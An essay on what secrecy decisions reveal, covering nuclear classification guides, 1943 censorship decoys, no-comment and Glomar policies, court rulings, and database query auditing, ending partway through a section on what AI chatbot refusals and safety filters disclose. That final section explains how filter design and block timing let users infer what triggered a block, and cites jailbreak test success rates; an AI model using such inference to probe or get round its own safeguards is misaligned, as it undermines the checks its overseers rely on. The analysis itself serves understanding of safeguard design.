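Nuclear classification guides need not include a duration, because Restricted Data stays secret until officials decide to release it. The Atomic Energy Act also does not divide this information into levels. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report on how the government restricts ideas that originate outside it, notes that the Energy Department borrowed the levels it uses from the ordinary classification system.

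### An entry from the nuclear weapons guide

In his last letter to Hans Bethe, which stayed secret until 2001, Ray Kidder quoted the entry that made the drawings in Edward Teller's encyclopedia article secret. The entry was paragraph 413 of CG-W-4, a joint guide of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. Morland's edition of the correspondence shows that it is a single sentence, with no measurements or explanation. It begins "The mere fact that" and states something about how the main parts of a weapon are arranged. It then extends the rule to information that reveals a closely related point, and ends with a code for Secret Restricted Data.

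Bethe knew the subject as well as almost anyone alive, but he had judged the article by whether it would give a foreign scientist a useful hint. Kidder only had to compare the drawings with the entry, which was worded precisely enough that he could classify a picture without arguing about its usefulness. Bethe accepted the correction. If the entry had covered only "sensitive design features", the two men could have gone on disagreeing.

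The same wording would have confirmed the drawings to an outsider. A drawing in an encyclopedia may be an artist's guess, but officials write a guide for their own staff and have no reason to include false statements in it. They also have no judge to persuade, unlike the officials who swore affidavits against *The Progressive*. Suppose a guide would include a particular statement with probability 0.5 if it were true, and 0.001, by mistake, if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 500, so a reader who had thought the statement 10 per cent likely would now think it 98 per cent likely. These figures are invented, but a guide should be among the strongest forms of confirmation available.

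A government could plant false entries in its classification guide to make a stolen copy less reliable. But classifiers would waste effort protecting false information, and engineers who used the guide might believe it. The government would also have to keep a list of the false entries, which would be at least as sensitive as the guide.

### From the Tolman committee to the Energy Department

Until Hiroshima, the bomb project had little need for a detailed guide to what it could release, because almost everything about it was secret, including its existence. In late 1945 General Groves asked a committee of scientists under Richard Tolman, a physical chemist who had advised him during the war, to consider what the government could safely publish. Early in 1946 the committee recommended releasing much of the basic science while keeping weapons and production methods secret. The project based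 its first declassification guide on the committee's work.

John Manley wrote in *Physics Today* about the programme that followed, describing a conflict between security and openness that scientists themselves arbitrated. He sympathised with colleagues who had to wait while the programme's "complex machinery" processed their papers.

The new Atomic Energy Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of documents in January 1947 and took more than a year to release much of the information in them. It put classification officers at its main sites and set up a committee of senior reviewers to keep their decisions consistent. In August 1948 it opened all mathematics and instrumentation, along with physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90. Because this rule closed whole areas of research instead of identifying particular secrets,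 it would reveal little even if foreign scientists read it. The Smyth Report had already made public the importance of uranium and plutonium. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations, the rule effectively prevented any open research on either element.

The Commission's successors have needed finer distinctions. The U.S. Department of Energy says its classification office continuously reviews nuclear secrecy policy, develops guides and recommends what to declassify. In its manual *DOE M 475.1-1B* (2007), the department sets out how it appoints the officials who do this work. The Los Alamos laboratory (LANL) gives its derivative classifiers a handbook with a chapter on guides. These procedures can be public because they explain how to use a guide's entries without disclosing what the entries protect.

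Officials do not treat every guide as secret, and some have become public. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy released its *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005) in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

### Publishing part of the list

One common compromise is an unclassified guide with a classified supplement. In the aircraft example, the ministry could circulate topics 2.1 and 2.2 widely and put 2.3 in the supplement. If the open guide includes the line "2.3, water landings: see supplement", it gives away most of the secret. If the ministry omits the line but keeps the numbering, readers see a gap between 2.2 and 2.4. Renumbering the entries removes the gap, but then a classifier who has only the open guide doesn't know there is something to look up. The ministry could refer readers to the supplement for everything about the aircraft, but it would then have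 to give many more people access to it.

Officials can also publish what is no longer secret. The Energy Department has issued lists of its declassification decisions since 1946, so that people can discuss the released facts safely. Some entries include a warning that any elaboration is still classified, or specify which details the released fact leaves out. These warnings protect employees who might otherwise assume that a whole subject was open, but they also show a foreign reader that there is more to know about that fact. If every entry carried the same warning, it would not reveal which facts had sensitive details behind them, but employees would probably stop paying attention to it.

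Patent examiners need a list too, because they decide which applications to send to defence officials for a secrecy review. The House committee found that the list the armed services gave the Patent Office had been secret since 1971. But in 1976 the Energy Department's predecessor sent examiners an unclassified one. It covered all nuclear reactors, down to their shielding and loading mechanisms, as well as radioactive sources for sterilising food and controlling pests. Most of this was obviously not a weapons secret, so a reader could not easily pick out the few applications that would worry officials. The drawback was that reviewers had to look at many harmless inventions. The list was still somewhat informative, because it also included lasers of any power if the applicant proposed using them to separate isotopes.

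### The decoys of 1943

Wartime censors tried to hide the purpose of a list by padding it. On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every American radio station. The note asked them not to mention atomic energy or atomic fission, or military uses of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons, the New York Review of Science Fiction reports. It also named nine substances: polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

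In a passage from his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, Groves explained that officials wanted to prevent speculative articles as well as leaks, and had added words such as "yttrium" to camouflage the list's purpose. The nine names include ytterbium but not yttrium. Both elements are named after the same Swedish village, so Groves or an editor may have confused them. His account is good evidence that the list contained decoys, but it does not show which of the other names were decoys.

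Suppose that five of the nine elements mattered and four were decoys, and that a foreign chemist started with about 90 elements to consider. Seeing the list would raise the chemist's estimate of the chance that a listed element mattered from about 6 per cent to 56 per cent. The decoys kept that figure from being 100 per cent, but the list would still have been very informative. Price would have needed 45 decoys to bring the figure down to 10 per cent, and editors who had to avoid 50 elements could hardly have printed an article about coins or table salt.

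The decoys also could not hide the subject, because the same note named atomic fission. At best they could keep a reader from learning which of the less familiar elements the project was using. They were useful only if an enemy agent got the note, which was quite possible with more than 13,000 recipients.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Colonel Franklin Matthias persuaded newspapers around Hanford, the site of the plutonium reactors, not to write about the site and promised to tell them when the story broke. This was easier to request without disclosing anything technical, because the editors needed to know only the name of the place. It would not have worked nationally, where the censors had to stop people from writing about an idea.

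### Bound by rules they could not read

An employee with a clearance can look up an entry in the guide or ask a classification officer. Howard Morland and Charles Hansen, the amateur whose letter ended the *Progressive* case, could do neither, although the government applied the Atomic Energy Act to both. Judge Warren rejected *The Progressive*'s argument that the law was too vague because it did not give citizens fair notice of what was Restricted Data and what officials had declassified.

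Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, had made this complaint long before the case. In 1957 he told a congressional committee that nobody outside the declassification division knew for certain what was secret. "Outsiders dare not publish an original thought", he said, or anything else they did not know to be stale. He was talking mainly about peaceful atomic energy, where the uncertainty burdened universities and companies that had no interest in bombs.

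An outsider could send the government a draft and ask, as *The Progressive* did, but an honest answer would reveal something about the guide. Representative Paul McCloskey told the House committee that he thought the Energy Department was right to say it could not review private citizens' work in advance and still do its job. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, faced a similar problem with academic work on cryptography. The committee summarised the agency's position as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why," and warned that researchers who submitted papers voluntarily would lose patience if the agency drew no distinctions between them.

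The Atomic Energy Commission spent years trying to write a public rule for outsiders. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described the effort in a study the committee printed with its report. A 1964 draft defined its scope largely as whatever an existing regulation did not cover. An industry group found this inadequate and asked for specific categories, so the staff wrote five. After the Commission published a version in 1967, the New York City Bar Association objected that the rule would violate free speech rights. The Commission's lawyers then sharpened the definitions, but other staff members complained that the new ones left loopholes that might let secrets out.

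The Commission gave up in 1969, at least as much because it doubted that Congress had authorised such a rule as because the rule was hard to draft. But the staff's objection would apply to any published definition. A definition clear enough to obey also shows where the restriction stops, and a broad one that hides the boundary restricts people who have done nothing dangerous.

Congress extended the problem to unclassified information in 1981, when it allowed the Energy Department to restrict certain nuclear information, such as security measures at weapons plants. When the department proposed rules in 1983, universities and librarians objected that the rules were too broad and unclear. Old unclassified reports had no stamp to warn librarians, as classified reports do, and librarians could have found out which pages were sensitive only if the department had identified them. The department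 revised the rules before issuing them in 1985.

Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that merely possessing Restricted Data was not a crime, and that the government could not require private researchers to submit their work for clearance. To convict a private citizen of disclosing such data, prosecutors had to prove that he intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. But the government could obtain a court order against publication without a criminal trial.

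McCloskey thought the uncertainty had become a means of control. He asked the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law. Fygi replied, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases", though he denied that this was a deliberate policy. McCloskey introduced a bill to exempt lawfully published information and anything derived from it, and to require proof of specific intent. The bill would have given writers a rule they could apply in a library without seeing a guide. It would also have permitted what worried the government about Morland, the assembly of public facts into something nobody had published before. The full committee reserved judgement on the *Progressive* case because it had not yet received the court papers that the government had agreed to release that September.

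### What the decisions still reveal

If the guide is secret, outsiders can't read all its entries at once, but they can still see some of the decisions officials make under it. A blacked-out line suggests that some entry applied, although it does not show which one or how it was worded.

Suppose one in ten passages in a document contains something listed in the guide. If careful reviewers using the guide cut 95 per cent of those passages and 2 per cent of the others, a cut passage has an 84 per cent chance of containing a listed item. Reviewers without a guide might cut 80 per cent of the sensitive passages and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, and a cut passage would then have only a 31 per cent chance of being sensitive. With a good guide, reviewers protect more secrets and remove less harmless text, but each cut becomes a better clue to what is secret, just as each lawsuit is a better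 clue when an agency sues selectively.

A patent secrecy order gives a clue to what is sensitive, but officials can limit who sees it. In 1980, the Energy Department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. Fygi told the House committee that the officials in charge could remember only one case in 14 years in which the department's predecessors had sponsored an order on a private invention that contained no Restricted Data. An inventor who received such an order could therefore be almost certain that the application contained Restricted Data, though not that the invention worked. But the order forbade the inventor to disclose the invention, and the Patent Office kept the application confidential, so the clue reached only the inventor. A lawsuit against a magazine would have revealed it to the public.

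Even under this system, officials' decisions revealed some information over time. In 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for a patent on fuel pellets for fusion. The government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted the order four years later. According to the committee's report, the decision to lift it followed a guide called CG-LF-2. Brueckner could tell from this decision, without seeing the guide, that officials no longer considered the contents of his application secret.

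Outside scientists had also noticed the secrecy in this field. Samuel Goudsmit, who edited *Physical Review Letters*, wrote in a January 1973 editorial that "The new secret subject is fusion, more specifically laser-induced fusion." Kidder cited the editorial to Bethe as proof that physicists around the world had known for years where to look. It drew attention to a fairly small field without revealing the secret itself.

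Knowing that boundary put foreign researchers in an awkward position. In 1977 Richard Sigel, one of the German researchers who had worked out the secret approach to fusion, asked Kidder, an American weapons designer, whether his institute should concentrate on it or avoid it. Either answer would have been revealing. Sigel's superior, Siegbert Witkowski, thought they should study everything that was physically important and neither stress nor avoid the sensitive part. Kidder declined to comment on Sigel's speculations but agreed with Witkowski. He recommended a broad programme of experiments "without prejudice", which he could have done even if the approach had been worthless.

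## How governments try to restrict without confirming

When Ray Kidder declined to comment on a German colleague's speculations, he did what the United States Energy Department now requires of everyone with access to nuclear secrets. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations and still in force in July 2026, forbids them to confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of Restricted Data that appears in the open literature.

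### The no-comment policy

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) tells employees how to follow this policy. A staff briefing by the Department of Energy (2014) explains that the policy is needed because a comment can draw attention to the information, confirm that it is secret, or confirm that it is accurate. The first two effects are mainly attention signals, and the third is confirmation.

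The bulletin defines a comment as any activity, spoken or not, that would let someone without a clearance find secret information or learn that it is secret or correct. Employees may read a public article that contains secrets, and may collect articles on nuclear weapons, but they must not collect only the articles that contain secrets. They may cite a well-known book if most of it is harmless and the citation doesn't point to the secret part. Postol's list of page numbers in the *Progressive* case would have broken this rule. Employees who come across a document online that is marked as classified usually don't need their computers wiped, because wiping them could draw attention to the document.

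A no-comment policy works only if officials apply it to false claims as well as true ones. Suppose newspapers print 20 rumours about where a country stores its nuclear weapons, and four of them are right. Officials answer "no comment" to all four. The table shows what readers can learn from this, depending on how many of the 16 false rumours officials deny instead.

| False rumours that get "no comment" | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a rumour is true after "no comment" | False rumours left undenied |
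|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 8 |
| All 16 | 1 | 20% | 16 |

In the first row, "no comment" confirms the rumour, but in the last row readers learn nothing from it, because they already knew that one rumour in five was right.

Officials are most tempted to break the rule when a rumour is both false and damaging. Suppose five of the 20 rumours also allege a dangerous accident, and only one of the five is true. If officials deny the four false accident stories and otherwise keep to the rule, their silence confirms the fifth, though it reveals nothing about the other 15 rumours.

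The bulletin allows employees to comment in a talk or at a press conference if they know that the specific information is unclassified, but warns that "selective use of 'No Comment' may result in confirming classified information". It suggests that they instead say they do not comment on "this type of information" when asked about subjects such as the explosive power of weapons or where the military keeps them. Employees have to choose this reply based on the type of question, whatever the answer is, so someone who has already answered three questions of the same type can't use it convincingly for the fourth.

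In 2014, the regulation quoted in the bulletin covered only classified information. The current one also covers information that an employee suspects is Restricted Data. Employees now have to stay silent about more claims that turn out to be harmless, so their silence reveals somewhat less. But the policy also stops the best-informed people from correcting mistakes in the public debate. The bulletin allows exceptions for safety, public health and the environment, where leaving a false story uncorrected could hurt someone.

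### Neither confirm nor deny

The Freedom of Information Act allows anyone to request records from the United States government. An agency that refuses to release a record normally has to admit that the record exists, and sometimes this would give away the secret. In March 1975, several news organisations reported that a research ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* really belonged to the government, which had secretly used it to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Other stories described how the Central Intelligence Agency had tried to persuade journalists not to publish.

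Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for its records of these attempts. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, which lawyers now call a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the appeals judge Wright (1976) compared this to the CIA refusing to show her a document that stated whether it had the records.

A Glomar response neither confirms nor denies that records exist. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, described it as proper when the existence or non-existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure. If the CIA told everyone without a file that it had found nothing, and gave a Glomar response only to people with one, each Glomar response would confirm that a file existed. The CIA therefore also has to give the response to people without a file, who then cannot find out that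 they don't have one.

The Glomar response could do little about what people already knew in Phillippi's case. The journalists the CIA had contacted did not need an official record to know about it, and some had written about it. The government also undermined its own position in a Los Angeles tax case by disclosing that it owned the ship. Wright noted that this forced it to retreat from its refusal to confirm or deny any involvement. One part of the government had wanted to stop the county from collecting its tax, while another wanted to keep the ship's ownership secret. A Glomar response depends on silence even from offices that would gain by disclosing the information.

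Old statements can also defeat a refusal to confirm or deny. In the 2007 case, a researcher had asked for CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose murder in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The CIA would not confirm or deny that it had any, although its director had read from some of them to Congress that year. The court held that by doing so he had acknowledged that the records existed.

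### Sealed filings and closed hearings

A government that has to prove its case in court can file evidence under seal or ask the judge to hear witnesses in private. In the earlier example of ten ideas for a secret device, sealing the official's sworn statement would have kept outsiders' probability at 0.67 instead of letting it rise above 0.99. Without such protection, the government may have to choose between keeping its secret and pursuing its case, as it did when the Navy would not testify against the *Chicago Tribune*.

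The other side cannot answer sealed evidence. The first judge in Phillippi's case read two secret affidavits, did not let her lawyer see them, and ruled for the CIA. Wright accepted that a judge might have to do this when an agency would not say whether records existed, because there was nothing else to examine. But he pointed out that the judge would then hear no criticism from anyone who wanted the information released. He sent the case back and required the CIA first to explain its position publicly, in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge it.

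One of the three judges, MacKinnon, dissented because he thought the CIA's own statute exempted it from such procedures. He also objected that the majority would require the agency to disclose top secret information in order to protect it. This goes too far, because an agency can often explain why an answer would do harm without giving the answer. But the public explanation in this dispute shows that he was partly right. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, had sworn in a related case that acknowledging which agencies were involved would reveal "the nature and purpose of the Program". A reader could infer that a programme existed, that its purpose was sensitive, and that naming the agencies would reveal that purpose.

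Sealing also fails if officials leave the revealing statements out of the sealed filings, as Brown and Rosengren did in 1979, or if the sealed papers leak. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the appeals judge Haynsworth admitted that judges' chambers were poorly equipped to guard highly sensitive documents. The CIA had withheld secrets even from the trial judge in that case, giving him documents marked top secret with everything blacked out except the disputed passage. He objected that he couldn't tell whether the visible passage was the reason for the marking. Haynsworth ruled that the trial judge should presume the passage was secret if it met the criteria, which resolved the legal problem but left nobody outside the CIA able to check.

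### Why an official's word adds something

The *Knopf* case concerned a book about the CIA by former CIA employee Victor Marchetti and former State Department employee John Marks. Both had signed secrecy agreements, but they argued that they should be able to publish facts that had already appeared in the press. Haynsworth disagreed, because readers know that reports from uncertain sources may be wrong, but would tend to believe an official "in a position to know of what he spoke". He added that Marchetti and Marks, unlike strangers, would make a published story more credible by repeating it. Warren relied on this distinction four years later when he kept the injunction against *The Progressive* in place.

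Haynsworth's argument is consistent with a simple probability calculation. Suppose readers think a newspaper story is 40 per cent likely to be true, and officials are a hundred times as likely to confirm the story if it is true as if it is false. Confirmation then raises the probability to 98.5 per cent. If readers were already 99 per cent sure, it raises the probability only to 99.99 per cent. Haynsworth recognised that a fact might be so widely believed that confirmation "would add nothing to its weight". But he thought judges would have great difficulty identifying such cases, and left them to a committee of officials.

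He also worried that people would leak a secret and then claim it was public. Marks had refused five times to say whether he was the source of five magazine articles that the publisher offered as proof that the information was already out. If an anonymous article could release an official from his promise, the official could write one himself. This is a good reason to hold former officials to their agreements, but a weaker reason to treat a fact as secret when many independent sources have reported it, because no single leaker could have arranged that.

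Courts then had to decide how closely an official statement must match the requested information. Alan Fitzgibbon was a historian studying Jesús de Galíndez, an exiled critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. Galíndez disappeared in New York in 1956. The CIA identified some 551 relevant documents and released 21 in full. A trial judge ordered the agency to disclose the location of one overseas station because a congressional committee had revealed it in 1975.

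*Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Sentelle, 1990) reversed the order and set three conditions for official acknowledgment. The information requested must be as specific as what the government has already released and must match it, and the earlier release must have been an official and documented disclosure. The congressional report covered 1960 and 1961, so it did not match Fitzgibbon's request for information about 1956. Sentelle reasoned that the CIA's activities and relationships in a country can change even when the regime does not. The ruling also shows how hard it is to discuss a secret without disclosing it, because it quotes the trial judge's remark that the withheld documents "would confirm a presence dated to 1956" in the Dominican Republic, which is much of what the CIA was trying to withhold.

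The test can also exclude statements that most readers would believe. The government's personnel office had acknowledged that a man named Frugone had a relationship with the CIA, but the D.C. Circuit (1999) held that this was not official because it came from a different agency. In another case, the CIA had confirmed that the blacked-out information in an FBI report included unspecified information from the CIA. The D.C. Circuit (2011) found that this did not acknowledge any particular record. A careful outsider would learn something from either statement, but the courts were deciding only whether an agency had given up its right to refuse.

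### The detention site in Poland

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could refuse to confirm a fact that was already widely known. The CIA captured Abu Zubaydah in Pakistan in 2002, held him at secret sites abroad and tortured him. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2014 that one of the sites was in Poland. Polish prosecutors were investigating, and Zubaydah asked an American court to let his lawyers question James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two contractors who had designed the interrogation programme. The government had declassified much about his treatment, but refused to confirm or deny which countries were involved.

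A lower court ruled that the site in Poland was no longer a secret, and that Mitchell and Jessen, as private citizens, could not officially confirm anything. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected both points. He wrote that the two men had worked so closely with the CIA that their testimony would amount to a statement from the agency. The CIA's director had also said that foreign intelligence services cooperate because they trust the agency to keep the relationship secret, even after others have exposed it. The Court ordered Zubaydah's request dismissed.

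Breyer's argument is mainly about what other governments learn about the CIA. After the European judgment, testimony by two contractors could hardly have changed how likely readers thought it was that the site was in Poland. But if the agency confirmed a partner's role whenever a newspaper or foreign court had exposed it, a government considering whether to help would know that the promise of silence lasted only until the first credible leak. If the CIA confirmed some countries' roles and not others, people might also learn more from its silence about the rest. Official acknowledgment can also force a government to respond to something it would have preferred to ignore. Scowcroft made a similar claim when he swore that acknowledging the *Glomar Explorer*'s sponsor could damage foreign relations.

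Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. He wrote that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens". The events were about twenty years old, and a former Polish president had spoken publicly about the site. Gorsuch thought dismissing the case might spare the government some embarrassment but would not protect a secret. He recalled the 1953 case in which the Supreme Court set out the modern rules for government secrecy claims. The widows of men killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report, and the government said releasing it would reveal secrets. The report became public decades later and described negligence but no significant secrets.

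The dissent's argument is strongest for Poland, whose prosecutors wanted the information. It is less convincing for other countries, which might still care whether the CIA keeps its promises. But nobody outside the CIA can easily test how much they care, and the officials who predict that they will care benefit if the courts accept that prediction. Gorsuch wanted judges to examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to them.

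Justice Elena Kagan took a middle position. She agreed that the location was still a protected secret, but would have let the contractors testify about Zubaydah's treatment with references to the location removed. This would have restricted less, but the majority thought almost any useful answer would tend to confirm the location, because everyone knew the request came from a Polish investigation.

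### Restricting a whole category

Officials can restrict everything of a certain kind instead of judging each item separately. Any one item is then equally likely to be restricted whether or not it is sensitive (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the restriction doesn't reveal which items are sensitive. Outsiders still learn that the subject is important, as they would from lawsuits over every article on bomb design. Officials can also add decoys to a list of restricted items, as the wartime censors did, but they then have to invent harmless items that look plausible.

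In 1985, the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold its sources, including newspapers and people who do not know they are helping it. The Court reasoned that a foreign government could learn a lot from a list of the magazines the CIA reads. Relying on that decision, Judge Sentelle allowed the agency to withhold even well-known methods, such as interviewing people or checking airline passenger lists. The CIA's director had explained that monitoring international telephone calls is simple but works because adversaries do not know which calls the agency intercepts. If the CIA withheld only its most valuable methods and released the rest, each refusal would help adversaries work out which methods those were.

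The nuclear regulations similarly presume that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data, whether the weapon is in service or retired. If only current designs were secret, a refusal to release an old design could reveal that the military still used it. For nuclear tests, the regulations presume that the date, the place and a rough range for the explosive power, such as "less than 20 kilotons", are unclassified. Officials can then give everyone the same kind of answer without revealing the exact figure.

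But the regulations also contain a rule that can draw attention to sensitive work. The government can classify information that a private person has produced independently, but only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can decide to do so, and the department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice doesn't have to give any details, but readers still learn that somebody outside the government has come up with something officials want to keep secret. The rule does make it harder for officials to silence inventors without the public knowing.

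### Declassifying what cannot be held

A government can also reduce the number of secrets it has to react to. The Energy Department declassified the basic thermonuclear principle in 1979, according to its published list of declassification decisions. The entry is a single sentence stating in general terms how energy from a fission explosion ignites separate fusion fuel, followed by the warning that "any elaboration of this statement will be classified". Since then, the department's employees have been able to state the principle in public, and officials have had no reason to sue over an article that states only the principle.

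Releasing a fact also confirms it as strongly as possible. The department's sentence would have settled the matter for any foreign scientist who still doubted in 1979 that Morland had the right general idea. But the defence secretary had already sworn that Morland had the basic principles right, so there was little left to protect. The list dates the decision to the year of the lawsuit, which suggests a connection, but the entry gives no reason.

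Under the regulations, a leak does not automatically declassify information, but a senior official must consider releasing it if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". The policy has to be somewhat unpredictable, because if the department always released accurately leaked information within a year and never commented on inaccurate leaks, people could find out whether a leak was accurate by waiting. Officials deciding whether new information is Restricted Data must also consider whether it is so widely known that keeping it secret would damage the credibility of the classification system.

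When a government declassifies harmless documents, each document it still withholds becomes more likely to contain a real secret. Suppose officials withhold 1,000 documents on a subject, and 50 of them contain real secrets. Each withheld document has a 5 per cent chance of containing one. If officials release 800 harmless documents, the chance rises to 25 per cent for each of the remaining 200. Researchers gain access to 800 documents, but a spy has fewer left to search. The government may still benefit if it can guard 200 documents better than 1,000.

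Governments sometimes choose what to release for political reasons. Haynsworth mentions two such disclosures by senior officials. One revealed that the country was developing missiles with several independently aimed warheads, to counter pressure from Congress and the public to buy more missiles. The other described North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam, to increase support for the war. Both disclosures were accurate, but officials had picked the facts that helped their argument.

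### What breadth costs

Broad restrictions hide harmless material along with the secrets. In the *Knopf* case, the CIA first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti and Marks's manuscript but reduced them to 168 under challenge, so about half were evidently not worth defending. The publisher left blank spaces for the passages the CIA still wanted deleted and used bold type for those it had given up. Readers could therefore see where the CIA had changed its mind, which would not have been possible if it had asked for less at first.

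Researchers lose access to material that might never have harmed anyone. Fitzgibbon was studying events of 1956, but Sentelle ruled that the courts did not have to consider the age of the CIA's information about its sources and methods. The postwar rules on uranium and plutonium had similarly closed whole areas of science. In both cases, nobody could fully measure the loss, because the people best placed to use the information did not know what they were missing.

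Broad restrictions also make it easier to hide mistakes. The nuclear regulations forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But an outsider who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether officials are obeying this rule. Sentelle wrote that the issue in Fitzgibbon's case was possible harm, not embarrassment, and that the CIA's director, not the courts, should assess that harm. This lets the director, who has the most to lose from embarrassment, decide whether it is the real reason for the secrecy.

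The largest example may be the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, a committee of scientists secretly advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to develop it, and some of them warned that its destructive power would have no limit. The public could not read their report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that officials justified the secrecy by assuming that Soviet scientists would not think of a fusion weapon unless an American debate drew their attention to it. The Soviets thought of it independently. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that a public debate might have delayed the bomb and that the United States missed a chance to agree on a ban on such weapons.

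Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted such an agreement, but either way, the secrecy denied Americans the chance to argue about the hydrogen bomb decision before President Truman made it. Officials kept the subject from Soviet attention for only a few months, because Truman publicly announced in January 1950 that the United States would continue work on the bomb.

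## What an AI system's refusal reveals

Companies that run AI chatbots also withhold information, but they do it one question at a time, and users can usually see when it happens. A chatbot relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to write replies. Developers train the model to turn down certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. Some also add filters, separate programs that read the conversation and can stop a reply, so a refusal may come from the model or from a filter.

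### Blocking the question or blocking the answer

Suppose a defence ministry gives its employees a chatbot that can search its files, and one file records that a secret aircraft flies from the northern airfield. If a filter blocks every question about airfields, an employee who asks about the northern one learns only that airfields are sensitive. If the filter instead lets the chatbot draft an answer and blocks any draft that mentions the aircraft, a block suggests that the files connect the northern airfield with something secret, because the employee asked only about the airfield.

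When an AI system refuses a question because of its subject, the refusal signals that the subject is considered sensitive. If the system drafts an answer first and refuses because of what the draft contains, the refusal can also confirm something about that content.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used both kinds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one filter for questions and another for answers, both trained on examples that Claude generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The replacement, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, evaluates the question and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. If this filter blocks a conversation, the user can't be sure how much the subject contributed to the block and how much the answer did.

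The timing of a block gives users a clue about what triggered it. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish requests the company blocked "before Claude responds" from those it blocked afterwards. If the filter stops an answer halfway, something in the text written so far probably contributed.

Users often learn nothing new when an AI system refuses a request because of its subject, since the company has already published which subjects trigger refusals. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, Anthropic lists three areas in which automated checks block requests: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. A biologist who gets a refusal learns little more than that the filter classified the question as biology.

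### Refusals that expose a number

Computer scientists studied refusals triggered by content in databases long before chatbots were common. A hospital might let researchers ask for totals and maximums but not for any one patient's record. A program called an auditor can refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose an individual value. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) examines how such refusals can themselves expose the values, and how to prevent this.

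Suppose a database holds three numbers, and a user already knows that the largest is 9. The user asks for the larger of the first two. The table shows how two kinds of auditor would respond.

| The larger of the first two numbers | What an answer would show about the third | Auditor that looks at the numbers | Auditor that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Only that it is no more than 9 | Answers | Refuses |
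| Less than 9 | That it is exactly 9 | Refuses | Refuses |

The auditor that looks at the numbers refuses only when an answer would expose the third number. A user who knows this rule can conclude from a refusal that the third number is 9, which the auditor was supposed to hide.

Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give a case in which one refusal exposes every number. A user knows that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, but the auditor refuses to give it. If the largest were 7, the user could not work out the other two, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The answer would reveal the other two only if the largest were 5, because all three numbers would then have to be 5.

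In another of his examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow a number down to a range one unit wide. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, which shows that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then reveals that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor had checked the second question against its earlier answers but not against its earlier refusal.

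As a remedy, Kenthapadi and his colleagues proposed an auditor that decides whether to refuse using only the questions and past answers, without looking at the hidden numbers. They call it simulatable because users could work out for themselves whether it would refuse. A refusal therefore gives them no new information about the data. In the first example, this auditor refuses the question about the first two numbers whatever they are, much as the CIA must give a Glomar response even to people who have no file. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the 9, two-thirds of these refusals protect nothing. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposed another way to keep refusals from disclosing data, for sums, maximums and several other kinds of question.

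Like the simulatable auditor, a chatbot filter that reads only the question cannot reveal anything about the answer, because its decision cannot depend on the answer. A filter that reads the draft can let more harmless conversations through, but its blocks reveal something about the draft. Users can still infer much less from a block than from a refusal in the database example, where the auditor follows a known rule without mistakes and the stored numbers are correct. Chatbot filters make mistakes, their exact rules are usually unpublished, and the draft may be wrong.

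### Why a more precise filter gives more away

Anthropic tested its first filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden answers. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the share of harmless requests that Claude refused was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, which was not a statistically significant increase. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of use. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on the system, gives the same figure for requests from real users.

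To see how this changes what a block reveals, suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them for something forbidden, and either filter would block 95 of those 100. The number of forbidden requests is invented. The 95 per cent rate comes from the test of the first filter and is assumed to hold for the second.

| | First filter | Newer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
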